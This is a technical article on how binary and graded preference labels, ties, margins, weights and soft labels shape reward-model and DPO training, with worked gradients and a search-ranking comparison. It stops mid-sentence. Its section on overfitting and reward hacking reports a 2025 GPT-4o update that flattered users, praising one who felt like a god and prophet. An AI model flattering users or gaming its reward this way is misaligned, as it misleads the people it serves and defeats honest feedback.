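# Graded and binary preference labels in training reward models and policies

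## How preference labels train reward models and policies

Preference labels are judgments of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers collect them from people or other AI systems and use them to train a language model to give the kind of response raters favor, a procedure usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A binary label records only the winner, while richer labels can also record a tie or how much better the winner is. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an early paper on the method, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on human comparisons of short video clips, and let raters mark two clips as equally good. Conventional datasets for language models don't let raters mark ties.

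In HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, a user asks for help setting up an outdoor running routine. The dataset marks the response "What kind of running are you interested in?" as preferred over "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, give this pair as an example of a near tie. Across ten reward models that another group had trained on the dataset, the preferred response scored higher by an average of 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22. That average difference corresponds to a 50.07% chance of being preferred.

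The label for this pair depends on the options the rater has. Under forced choice, where the rater must pick a winner, the label is "first response better", the same label the pair would get if the second response were gibberish. With a tie option, many raters would probably call the two equal. On a seven-point scale from −3 (first response much better) through 0 (equally good) to 3 (second response much better), the pair would get a 0, or perhaps a −1 from a rater who likes that the first question mentions running.

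### From labels to rewards

Developers can train a language model on the labels directly, with a method described below, or they can first fit a reward model, as in the classic form of RLHF. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. In the standard construction, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a small linear layer added to a language model turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into the reward.

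Nobody tells the reward model what the scores should be. It has only winners and losers to go on, so developers need an assumption that connects scores to choices. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a positive strength p and sets the chance that A beats B to p_A / (p_A + p_B). Now write each strength as p = e^r, where r is the reward, and divide top and bottom by e^(r_A):

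P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(Δ)

Here Δ is the reward difference, A's score minus B's, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Taking the logarithm of that probability and flipping the sign gives the loss for one pair, with Δ now the winner's score minus the loser's:

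loss = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ))

At Δ = 0 the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the winner leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 when the winner trails by 2. It never reaches zero, so widening the winner's lead always lowers it further. At Δ = 0 the gradient that moves the scores apart is half its maximum size, whether the rater saw a large difference between the responses or chose at random. If a hundred raters judged the pair about running and split evenly, their gradients would cancel at exactly Δ = 0. With a single rater, only labels on similar pairs can counteract the gradient.

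The predicted preference between two responses depends only on Δ, the difference between their rewards. Adding 5 to both rewards leaves Δ unchanged, so the prediction stays the same. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state the general rule in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Two reward functions predict the same preferences if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. So if an answer to a cooking question gets a reward of 3 and an answer to a coding question gets 1, those rewards can't be used to tell which answer is better.

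The size of Δ represents only how often A wins. A Δ of 1 means that A wins 73% of the time, a Δ of 2 means 88%, and a Δ of 3 means 95%. Binary labels therefore carry information about how far apart two responses are, through how often the lower-scoring response wins, but estimating that frequency takes many labels.

### From rewards to a policy

The language model that produces the responses is the policy. In the next stage it generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the scores. Left alone, this process would drift toward odd text that the reward model never saw in training and scores badly. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model. The policy maximizes

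average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) term is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of a response and the starting model's, averaged over the policy's own responses. β sets the weight of this penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of responses that the reward model scores accurately, and it also preserves variety in the responses.

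This problem has an exact solution. The best policy's probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. For two responses to the same prompt, the odds of the first over the second change by a factor of e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the first response's reward minus the second's.

That factor can be large. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to ask either question about the running routine, and β is 0.1. The ten scoring models had a standard deviation of 0.22 on this pair, so a model one standard deviation from the mean would have a Δ of about that size. The best policy under that model asks one question about nine times as often as the other. This can happen even if no rater had a real preference, and a second reward model trained on the same data might score the other question higher. Actual training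 stops short of the optimum but moves in this direction.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around and solved it for the reward:

r = β log(policy probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Since only reward differences matter, the last term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO objective, where π is the policy, π₀ the starting model, and w and l the winning and losing responses:

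loss = −log σ( β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)] )

The expression inside σ is again a reward difference, but here the policy's own probabilities define it. A forced label on two equal responses therefore directly changes the policy, which raises one response's probability relative to the other's. Both kinds of training use the label in the same place, so a change to the label or to the loss can apply to either. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) lists three ways developers have included preference strength in the loss: as a margin, as a weight, and as a soft label (a target between 0 and 1 instead of a hard winner).

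### Three things that "graded" can mean

Researchers use "graded" for three different measurements, and results about one don't necessarily hold for the others. An *item grade* is the score given to a single response, such as 4 out of 5 for helpfulness. A *comparison strength* is how much better one response in a pair is judged to be, such as "A is slightly better than B." A *rater share* is the fraction of a group of raters who preferred one response in a pair, such as four out of five preferring A.

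One dataset from NVIDIA contains all three. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters grade each response on a five-point scale and then compare the two responses on a scale from −3 to 3. Three to five people judged each pair. The difference between the two helpfulness grades had a correlation of 0.90 with the comparison score. But when two responses had the same helpfulness grade, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the grading scale is often too coarse to show a difference between tied responses.

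Raters could not choose 0 on the comparison scale, because Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal ratings, but 22% of the pairs still ended up at 0. For example, if two raters record −1 and a third records 1, the average is −0.33, which rounds to 0. The pair then looks like a tie, although no rater called it one. The team left pairs scored 0 out of reward-model training. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's larger follow-up dataset, which also gives raters six levels and has a seventh that only averaging can produce.

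The share of raters who prefer A is the most natural measurement for the Bradley-Terry model, which describes how often A wins, but human votes are expensive. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses language models as raters to simulate soft labels in its experiments and leaves majority votes by people to future work.

The share of raters who prefer a response can be a poor guide to how strongly they prefer it. Suppose two responses are identical except that one has a typo. If 95 of 100 raters pick the clean one, Δ is 2.9, even if all 95 would call it only slightly better. Two jokes in different styles might split the same raters 60 to 40, with strong feelings on both sides, and Δ would be 0.4. The typo's Δ on the Bradley-Terry scale is about seven times as large. If the reward is meant to reflect how much better a response is, and not only how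 reliably people prefer it, that information has to come from something other than the win rate.

In practice, weaker preferences are probably somewhat less consistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use memory, had participants judge some pairs a second time. They favored the same response again in 73.9% of the cases they had first called "much better" and in 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". With only 75 repeated comparisons, however, the gap could easily be due to chance.

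Many grades, whatever their form, are not used in the training loss. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to keep the direction of the preference and discard its strength.

### Overfitting and reward hacking

Both of these failures can start from labels on equal responses, and they are easy to confuse.

A model overfits when it fits the particulars of its training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones. If a reward model trains on the running pair twenty times, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens. The model may end up scoring one question 3 points above the other, which amounts to 95% confidence in what was close to a coin flip. Its accuracy rises on the training pairs but falls on new ones. Developers commonly guard against this by training on the data only once.

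Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what its designers wanted to measure. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, made it flatter users to an extreme degree. When one user described feeling like both a god and a prophet, the model praised the idea. Lambert discusses the case under over-optimization and notes that preference data can reinforce flattery if it gives too much weight to support and too little to accuracy. A reward model trained on such data could predict raters' choices on new pairs very well, without overfitting, and the policy would still learn to flatter.

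This difference limits what a held-out test can detect. Anthropic researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one of them. As Lambert recounts, after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. The comparison reveals errors specific to one reward model, but it would miss a preference for flattery shared by the raters in both halves.

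### The same choice in search ranking

Search engineers had to choose between binary and graded labels long before developers of language models did. To test a search system, assessors judge how relevant each document is to a query, and in most laboratory tests these judgments were binary. Järvelin and Kekäläinen objected to this in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques* (2002). In TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, a single sentence on the topic was enough for a document to count as relevant, so a sloppy system and an excellent one could get the same result. They proposed relevance grades, which ran from 0 to 3 in their own tests, together with measures that give a system more credit for placing highly relevant documents near the top.

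The best known of these measures is normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, gives a version that is common in web search, typically with five grades from 0 to 4. Each document earns a gain of 2^grade − 1, so a grade of 4 is worth 15 and a grade of 1 is worth 1. Dividing the gain by the logarithm of one plus the document's position makes lower positions count for less. The sum over the list is the discounted cumulative gain, DCG. Take a system that returns three documents with grades 2, 3 and 0, in that order:

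| Position | Grade | Gain | Discount, log₂(1 + position) | Gain ÷ discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 1.58 | 4.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The DCG is 7.42. The best possible order, with grades 3, 2 and 0, would have a DCG of 7 + 1.89 = 8.89, so the NDCG is 7.42 / 8.89 = 0.83. If every grade above 0 counts as relevant, the list becomes relevant, relevant, irrelevant. Its NDCG is then a perfect 1, which no longer reflects the system's mistake of ranking the grade-2 item above the grade-3 item.

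Training in search also resembles reward modeling. RankNet, the first ranking method Burges describes, takes pairs of documents with different grades for the same query and minimizes log(1 + e^(−Δ)), up to a scaling constant. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with documents in place of responses. Results from search carry over only partly, because a search engine uses its scores only to sort. Swapping two documents of equal grade leaves NDCG unchanged, so a spurious gap between their scores does not lower it. But a policy depends on the size of the gap, through the factor e^(Δ/β), so training will shift it toward the higher-scored of two equally good responses as readily as toward a response that is actually better.

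Two questions remain about labels for language models. The first is how much richer labels add, since developers can already estimate Δ from enough binary labels if the Bradley-Terry model holds. The second is how training handles equally good responses, which developers can force into a winner and a loser, label as ties, or discard.

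## How training losses treat ties and grades

A label changes the two rewards through the gradient of the loss with respect to Δ, the difference between them. Training raises Δ when the gradient is negative and lowers it when the gradient is positive, so the optimum is the value of Δ at which the gradient is zero. The gradient of the plain Bradley-Terry loss is σ(Δ) − 1, which is −0.269 at Δ = 1 and is negative for every finite Δ, so the loss has no finite optimum.

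Most of the numbers below are for a pair at Δ = 1, where the model scores response A one point above response B. The optimum for a label is the Δ that training on that label alone would produce. A real reward model uses the same parameters for every pair, so its scores are a compromise between many labels. All the formulas also apply to DPO.

### Ties under the Bradley-Terry loss

The simplest way to treat a tied pair is to drop it. The pair's gradient is then zero at every Δ, so the two scores depend entirely on what the model learned from other pairs. If longer responses won elsewhere in the data, the longer of two equal responses will probably score higher, and no label counteracts this. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta did something close to this, filtering out samples with similar responses before training the reward model.

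Developers can also pick the winner of a tie at random. At Δ = 1, the gradient is −0.269 if A wins and 0.731 if B wins. A single draw has no finite optimum. The average gradient is σ(Δ) − 0.5, which is 0.231 at Δ = 1 and zero only at Δ = 0. Random winners therefore move Δ toward zero on average, but with a lot of noise, since each draw's gradient differs from the average by exactly 0.5 at any Δ.

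A forced choice between equal responses works the same way if raters choose at random, as Liu, Ge and Zhu assume in their analysis. The assumption fails for a rater who settles ties by picking the longer response.

To remove the noise, developers can enter the tied pair twice, once with A as the winner and once with B. The loss is then −log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ), and its gradient is 2σ(Δ) − 1, which is 0.462 at Δ = 1. A soft label of 0.5 halves both the loss and the gradient, which becomes σ(Δ) − 0.5, or 0.231 at Δ = 1. Both losses are lowest at Δ = 0.

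In DPO, a Δ of zero means that the policy keeps the starting model's ratio between the probabilities of the two responses. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) show in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the ideal policy does this on a true tie. If the starting model produces A twice as often as B, a tie label keeps the ratio at two to one instead of making the responses equally likely.

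### The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

None of these treatments includes a probability that the rater calls a tie. The statisticians Rao and Kupper proposed a model that does in 1967. Suppose a rater perceives Δ plus random noise with a logistic distribution. Under forced choice, the rater picks A whenever the perceived difference is above zero, and this gives the Bradley-Terry model. Rao and Kupper reasoned that people cannot detect very small differences. In their model, a rater who perceives a difference smaller than log θ, in either direction, calls a tie:

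P(A wins) = σ(Δ − log θ)

P(B wins) = σ(−Δ − log θ)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins)

When θ = 1, there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. For larger θ, two equally good responses tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), which is a third for θ = 2, a half for θ = 3 and two thirds for θ = 5. Chen and colleagues set θ to 3 because they assumed that raters would call equally good responses a tie half the time. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, sets θ to 5.

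The loss for a tie is −log P(tie), which splits into three parts:

loss = −log σ(Δ − log θ) − log σ(−Δ − log θ) − log(θ² − 1)

The last term is constant if θ is fixed. The rest is the both-orders loss with each win shifted by log θ. The gradient is σ(Δ + log θ) − σ(log θ − Δ), which is zero only at Δ = 0. For θ = 2 and Δ = 1, it is 0.845 − 0.424 = 0.421, nearly twice the gradient of the soft label. A larger θ reduces the gradient at Δ = 1, to 0.366 for θ = 3 and 0.284 for θ = 5. If raters often call ties between responses that differ in quality, a tie is weaker evidence that the responses are equally good.

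The model also treats a win for A as stronger evidence that A is better, because the rater could have called a tie and still picked A. The loss for that win is −log σ(Δ − log θ). At Δ = 1 and θ = 2, its gradient with respect to Δ is −0.424, compared with −0.269 under Bradley-Terry.

Davidson (1970) started from a different requirement, an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce. As Chen and colleagues explain, the axiom sets the odds of a win by A over a win by B at e^Δ, and the Rao-Kupper model breaks it. At Δ = 1 and θ = 2, A wins 57.6% of the time and B wins 15.5%, so the odds are 3.7 when the axiom requires 2.7. Davidson kept the axiom and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

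P(A wins) = e^(Δ/2) / Z

P(B wins) = e^(−Δ/2) / Z

P(tie) = 2ν / Z, where Z = e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + 2ν

The parameter ν sets how common ties are, and equal responses tie with probability ν/(1 + ν). The gradient of the tie loss is half the difference between the two win probabilities. Setting ν = 0.5 gives equal responses a one-in-three chance of a tie, the same as θ = 2. The gradient at Δ = 1 is then 0.160.

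As ν approaches zero, that gradient approaches 0.231, the value for a soft label of 0.5. Davidson's model and the soft label are similar because both count a tie as half a win. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) shows that the fitted strengths in Davidson's model depend on each item's number of wins plus half its number of ties. According to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014), if every item is compared with every other equally often, the resulting ranking matches a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie.

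| Treatment of a tied pair | Gradient in Δ | Optimum | Gradient at Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | 0 | any Δ | 0 |
| Random winner | σ(Δ) − 1 or σ(Δ) | none for one draw, 0 on average | −0.269 or 0.731, average 0.231 |
| Both orders | 2σ(Δ) − 1 | 0 | 0.462 |
| Soft label 0.5 | σ(Δ) − 0.5 | 0 | 0.231 |
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 2 | σ(Δ + log θ) − σ(log θ − Δ) | 0 | 0.421 |
| Davidson, ν = 0.5 | [P(A wins) − P(B wins)] / 2 | 0 | 0.160 |

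The treatment of ties also affects how far apart a model scores responses that are not equal. Take a pair with a true Δ of 1, which a large group of raters judges with a tie option. Some raters will call it a tie, and a Bradley-Terry model has to do something with those votes. The Δ it ends up with depends on the treatment and on how raters decide to call a tie:

| Treatment of the tie votes | Learned Δ if raters follow Rao-Kupper, θ = 2 | Learned Δ if raters follow Davidson, ν = 0.5 |
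|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| Random winner or soft label 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Both orders, each at full weight | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Under Davidson's model, dropping ties loses data but does not distort Δ, because the odds of a win against a loss in the remaining data are still e^Δ. Under the Rao-Kupper model, dropping ties exaggerates Δ. Entering each tie in both orders at full weight counts it twice, which shrinks Δ the most.

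Liu, Ge and Zhu prove a general formula for the error in the learned Δ when raters follow the Rao-Kupper model and choose at random on ties. The learned Δ is always too close to zero, by at most log[(1 + θ²)/(2θ)], which is 0.22 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 5. They propose correcting the error during training so that developers can use datasets that never had a tie option, but developers must then get a value for θ from another source.

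### Margins, weights and soft labels

The plain Bradley-Terry loss treats a label of "significantly better" like any other win. Developers can use the grade by adding margins, weights or soft labels, whose values they set by hand.

Meta subtracted a margin m from the reward difference when it trained the reward models for its Llama 2 chat models:

loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

*Llama 2* (2023) reports tests of two sets of margins for the grades "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". The larger margins were 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the smaller ones were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to Δ is −σ(m − Δ), where m is the margin and Δ is the preferred response's reward minus the other's. For a margin of 3 at Δ = 1, it is −σ(2) = −0.881.

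With a margin of 3, training keeps pushing the scores apart even after they differ by 3. The gradient at Δ = 3 is still −0.5, and it never reaches zero. The margin loss is the same as the Rao-Kupper loss for a win with log θ = m. Chen and colleagues point out this connection for a version of DPO with a fixed offset. The margin of 0 for pairs in Llama 2's lowest category gives the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which pushes the two scores apart even if the rater was unsure. Meta removed the margin term for Llama 3 because it saw diminishing improvements as its dataset grew.

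Wang and colleagues moved the grade outside the logarithm and used it as a weight:

loss = −m log σ(Δ)

Scaled Bradley-Terry multiplies each pair's loss by a weight m of 3, 2 or 1, depending on the strength of the preference. Its gradient with respect to the reward margin Δ is −mσ(−Δ), which is −0.807 for a weight of 3 at Δ = 1. A weight of 3 has the same effect as including the pair three times in the dataset, so this loss, like standard Bradley-Terry, has no finite optimum.

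The names of these losses can be misleading. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) calls one of its baselines "Bradley-Terry Loss with Margin", but the formula multiplies the loss by the grade, so the grade is a weight rather than a margin. The weight is 10 for a good response against a bad one, 3 for adjacent quality levels, and 1 for two responses of the same level. Training therefore still treats one of two good responses as the winner and pushes their scores apart.

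The loss for a soft label p weights the two possible winners by p and 1 − p:

loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

For a soft label p, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference Δ is σ(Δ) − p, and the optimal Δ is log[p/(1 − p)]. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad et al.) gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example labels for four grades, which put the optima at 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. At Δ = 1, a pair labeled 0.95 has a gradient of −0.219, which is weaker than it would be with a binary label. A pair labeled 0.65 has a gradient of +0.081, because its scores are already further apart than the optimum.

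The value of p can also come from votes. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* defines a soft label as an estimate of the probability that one response beats the other, for example the share of raters who chose it. If four of five raters choose A, the optimal reward gap is 1.39. If all five do, p is 1 and the loss becomes the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which has no finite optimum.

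The differences between the losses are larger away from Δ = 1. Here are the gradients for a "significantly better" label when the model has the order badly wrong, when it scores A slightly higher, and when it already scores A much higher:

| Loss | Optimum | Gradient at Δ = −3 | Gradient at Δ = 1 | Gradient at Δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | none | −0.953 | −0.269 | −0.007 |
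| Margin 3 | none | −0.998 | −0.881 | −0.119 |
| Weight 3 | none | −2.858 | −0.807 | −0.020 |
| Soft label 0.95 | 2.94 | −0.903 | −0.219 | +0.043 |

A margin mainly keeps widening the gap between the two scores after the model has ranked the pair correctly. It has little effect on pairs the model gets badly wrong, because the plain gradient there is already close to its maximum of 1. A weight of 3 triples the gradient on every pair, so most of the increase goes to pairs the model gets wrong.

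Wang and colleagues argue for weights on similar grounds. With a grade of 3 and Δ = 1, the margin loss is 2.13 even though the model ranks the pair correctly, while the weighted loss is 0.94. They suggest that such a high loss could lead the model to move away from correct predictions. This can't happen on the pair itself, because both losses push Δ upward by almost the same amount here. It could only happen if widening this gap changed the scores of other pairs. Wang and colleagues also expect weights to be more robust to labeling errors, because raters make more of their mistakes on slight preferences, which get the lowest weight. That seems right on average, but when a rater enters "much better" for the wrong response, the error counts three times.

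When raters disagree, all of these losses have a finite optimum, but margins and weights affect it differently. If nine of ten raters call A significantly better and one calls B significantly better, the optimal reward gap under plain Bradley-Terry is log 9 = 2.20. A weight of 3 on every vote leaves the gap unchanged because both sides get the same weight, while a margin of 3 raises it to 5.08. Weights change the optimum when the two sides give different grades. If the nine call A only slightly better and the tenth still calls B significantly better, weights of 1 and 3 lower the gap to log 3 = 1.10.

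### Ordered logit and the all-threshold loss

A margin or soft label requires someone to decide in advance what each grade is worth. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn this from the data, with a standard statistical model for ordered categories. Ordered logit extends the Rao-Kupper model to more grades. The rater again perceives Δ plus logistic noise, but now several thresholds cut the line into intervals, one for each grade. A scale from −3 to 3 has seven intervals and six thresholds. If a grade covers the interval from a to b, its probability is

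P(grade) = σ(b − Δ) − σ(a − Δ)

and the loss can be written as

loss = −log σ(Δ − a) − log σ(b − Δ) − log(1 − e^(a − b))

The first term of the loss pushes Δ above the lower threshold a, and the second pushes it below the upper threshold b. The third depends only on the width of the interval. The gradient in Δ is σ(Δ − a) − σ(b − Δ), which is zero halfway between the thresholds, so the loss for every grade except the highest and lowest is minimized at a finite Δ.

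The top grade has no upper threshold, so its loss is −log σ(Δ − a), where a is the lower threshold. This is the margin loss with a as the margin, and no finite Δ minimizes it. *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) notes that with three outcomes the model is exactly Rao-Kupper. The thresholds are then −log θ and log θ. The paper also describes the adjacent categories model for graded comparisons, which becomes Davidson's model with three outcomes. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) places Bradley-Terry in the same family as Rao-Kupper. Both are cumulative link models, a class that includes ordered logit.

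The all-threshold loss, which Rennie and Srebro studied in 2005, does without a probability for each grade. It treats every threshold as a separate binary label. If the rater's grade lies above a threshold ζ, the loss includes −log σ(Δ − ζ), and if it lies below, the loss includes −log σ(ζ − Δ). Adding these up gives the gradient

Σ σ(Δ − ζ) − (number of thresholds below the grade)

where the sum runs over all thresholds. A score that is wrong by several grades is on the wrong side of several thresholds, so the penalties accumulate. (The formula as printed in *Beyond Binary Preferences* numbers the thresholds differently from the paper's ordered logit, and taken literally it would give the lowest positive grade the same target as a tie. The version here uses the ordered logit's intervals.)

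For an example, put the positive thresholds at 0.69, 2 and 3, with the negative ones at the same distances below zero. The lowest threshold is log 2, so it matches a Rao-Kupper model with θ = 2:

| Label | Ordered logit: optimum | Ordered logit: gradient at Δ = 1 | All-threshold: optimum | All-threshold: gradient at Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 0 | +0.421 | 0 | +0.743 |
| Slightly better | 1.35 | −0.155 | 1.35 | −0.257 |
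| Better | 2.5 | −0.612 | 2.8 | −1.257 |
| Significantly better | none | −0.881 | none | −2.257 |

At Δ = 1, the label "slightly better" barely changes the scores, while "significantly better" produces the same gradient as a margin of 3. The all-threshold gradients are larger because they sum six terms, but developers can offset the larger size with a lower learning rate.

### Why learned thresholds can grow without limit

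Letting the thresholds move creates a new problem, because scaling up all rewards and thresholds together can make a tie more probable. For a tied pair at Δ = 0 with thresholds at −1 and 1, the ordered logit gives the tie a probability of 0.46. Multiplying all rewards and thresholds by 3 raises that probability to 0.91, and multiplying by 10 instead raises it above 0.999. The pair stays in the middle of its interval, but the interval widens while the noise stays the same size.

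Afsharrad and colleagues prove that this holds in general for both losses. If some solution puts every training pair inside the interval for its label, then multiplying all rewards and thresholds by any number above 1 lowers the loss, which approaches zero as the multiplier grows, so no finite solution minimizes the loss. The Rao-Kupper model is the case with two thresholds, so the result also applies to it if θ is learned.

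The theorem requires every training pair to be in the right interval. The loss on a misplaced pair grows in proportion to the multiplier, so even a few misplaced pairs eventually stop the multiplier from growing. If two raters give the same pair different grades, at least one of the labels is misplaced. But most datasets keep a single label per pair, and a large model can fit nearly all of those labels, so the multiplier could become very large before it stops growing. In a training run by Afsharrad and colleagues on the HelpSteer3 dataset, thresholds and rewards kept growing throughout when nothing limited them.

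A simpler form of the problem occurs in tournaments. If a team has won all of its matches, the results put no upper limit on its strength. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* notes that finite estimates in the Rao-Kupper model depend on a condition about how wins connect the competitors, and it adds a penalty for data where the condition fails.

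Afsharrad and colleagues also add a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. In their tests, values of λ below 0.1 led to instability and values above 10 constrained the thresholds too much. With λ = 1, the thresholds settled within the first 100,000 training steps. With λ = 0.1, they moved in sudden jumps between stable periods, and the team's evaluation excluded model versions saved during those jumps.

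They write that the penalty ensures a finite optimum, which is true for the thresholds, but the penalty does not act on the rewards directly. With the thresholds held in place, ties and middle grades have finite optima but the top grade does not, so a flexible enough model could keep lowering its loss by raising Δ on the "significantly better" pairs alone. In training, the rewards settled too, between about 0 and 2 for preferred responses and between about −4 and −2 for rejected ones. One likely reason is that the pairs share parameters, so raising Δ on the top-grade pairs would also push middle-grade pairs out of their intervals.

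### Why the thresholds can be symmetric

The example above placed the thresholds symmetrically around zero. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the thresholds must be symmetric if the order of the responses doesn't matter, meaning that each grade is as likely at a reward difference of Δ as the opposite grade is at −Δ. The probability of the top grade, 3, at Δ is σ(Δ − ζ₃), where ζ₃ is the highest threshold. The probability of the bottom grade, −3, at −Δ is σ(Δ + ζ₋₃), where ζ₋₃ is the lowest threshold. These are equal for every Δ only if ζ₋₃ = −ζ₃. The same argument then applies to the next pair of thresholds, and so on inward. A seven-level scale therefore has three thresholds to learn instead of six.

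The order of two responses may affect which one raters prefer. In the HelpSteer2 comparisons, Wang and colleagues found that raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Raters may favor the response they read last, or better models may have written more of the second responses.

Separate thresholds for each side can account for raters' bias toward one position, but tie labels then train the model to score the response in one position higher. If the middle interval runs from −0.5 to 0.9, for example, a tie label pulls Δ toward 0.2. Randomizing the order of responses would cancel this effect on average. For reward models, symmetric thresholds seem the better default, because a response should get the same reward wherever it appears on the rater's screen. Afsharrad and colleagues also found that models trained with symmetric thresholds usually scored better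 on benchmarks.

### The dispute over modeling the rater

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, train on soft labels, with 0.5 for a tie, and call the Rao-Kupper model unnecessary for reward learning. They argue that predicting ties is useful in football, but a reward model only has to capture the overall trend of people's preferences. They add that the Rao-Kupper parameter θ is one more value to tune, and that extending the model to five levels would require two more.

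The practical objections are weak. Ordered logit extends the approach to more levels, and with symmetric thresholds a five-level scale needs only two threshold parameters. θ doesn't have to be tuned by hand either. *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (2010) learns it together with the rest of a search-ranking model, writing θ as 1 + e^α to keep it above 1. Chen and colleagues left it at 3 and report that this worked well.

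The argument about purpose is better, because a policy never uses the probability of a tie. On a tied pair, a soft label of 0.5 and the Rao-Kupper loss have the same optimum. But the extra parameter θ does change the spacing of unequal responses. If raters follow the Rao-Kupper model with θ = 2, soft labels shrink Δ by 11% when it is small and by 7% at Δ = 3. Since the policy depends on Δ/β, lowering β by about a tenth would undo most of this. With θ = 5, the shrinkage is 44% for a small Δ and 28% at Δ = 3, which no single β can correct. So θ matters little unless raters often call unequal responses tied.

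Afsharrad and colleagues object that margins, weights and soft labels aren't based on a model of how raters choose grades. Nothing therefore determines whether "significantly better" should count as 3 or 10, and developers have to retune the values whenever the scale changes. This is a fair criticism of margins and weights, but the method they propose still needs a value for λ, and the best value varied with the model and the dataset.

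Soft labels are easier to defend because Liu, Pan and colleagues supply a model of the rater. They assume that the average label equals the share of people who prefer A. If 80% of people prefer A, then on a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, raters might choose A 60% of the time and call a tie the other 40%, which averages 0.8. The soft-label loss then recovers the correct Δ of 1.39. Dropping the ties would leave only wins for A, so the loss would have no finite optimum. For finer scales, they propose telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response, so the 0.75 label follows from the instructions instead of being a guess.

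People probably don't grade this way. In the earlier case of two responses that differ only by a typo, 95 of 100 raters prefer the clean one. Suppose every rater calls their favorite "slightly better" and developers code this as 0.75 or 0.25. The average label is then 0.725, not the 0.95 that the assumption requires, and minimizing the soft-label loss gives Δ = 0.97. Ordered logit with the thresholds from the example gives 1.25, and binary labels on the same votes give 2.94. The soft labels no longer estimate how many people prefer the clean response, but a Δ near 1 may be closer to what a developer wants for a typo.

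## What statistical theory says extra label levels are worth

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, enough binary labels determine Δ, so extra levels can only reduce the number of labels needed. If raters' choices don't reveal how much better one response is, graded labels may also provide information that no number of binary labels could. Theoretical work exists on both cases, and its results depend heavily on its assumptions about raters.

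### Less noise in each label

Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that graded labels are never worse than binary ones on a standard measure of how easily a model overfits. They assume, as above, that the average label on a pair equals the share of people who prefer A.

For the earlier pair, where that share is 0.8, binary labels are 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so their variance is 0.16. On the three-level scale, the earlier mix of 60% wins and 40% ties has a variance of 0.06. If raters using a five-level scale with steps of 0.25 choose 0.75 in 80% of cases and 1 in the rest, the variance falls to 0.01.

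The soft-label loss is linear in the label, so its average over many labels depends only on the average label. With unlimited data, all three scales therefore lead to the same reward model. One scale can have an advantage only when the dataset is finite, because a flexible model can then fit the noise in the labels.

Rademacher complexity measures that flexibility. Attach a random sign ε, +1 or −1, to each of n training examples, and find the model whose losses line up best with the signs:

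R = average of max over models of (1/n) Σ ε × loss

If R is high, some model in the class can match almost any pattern, and a low training loss is weak evidence of a low loss on new data. The usual bound, which holds for every model in the class with probability at least 1 − δ, is

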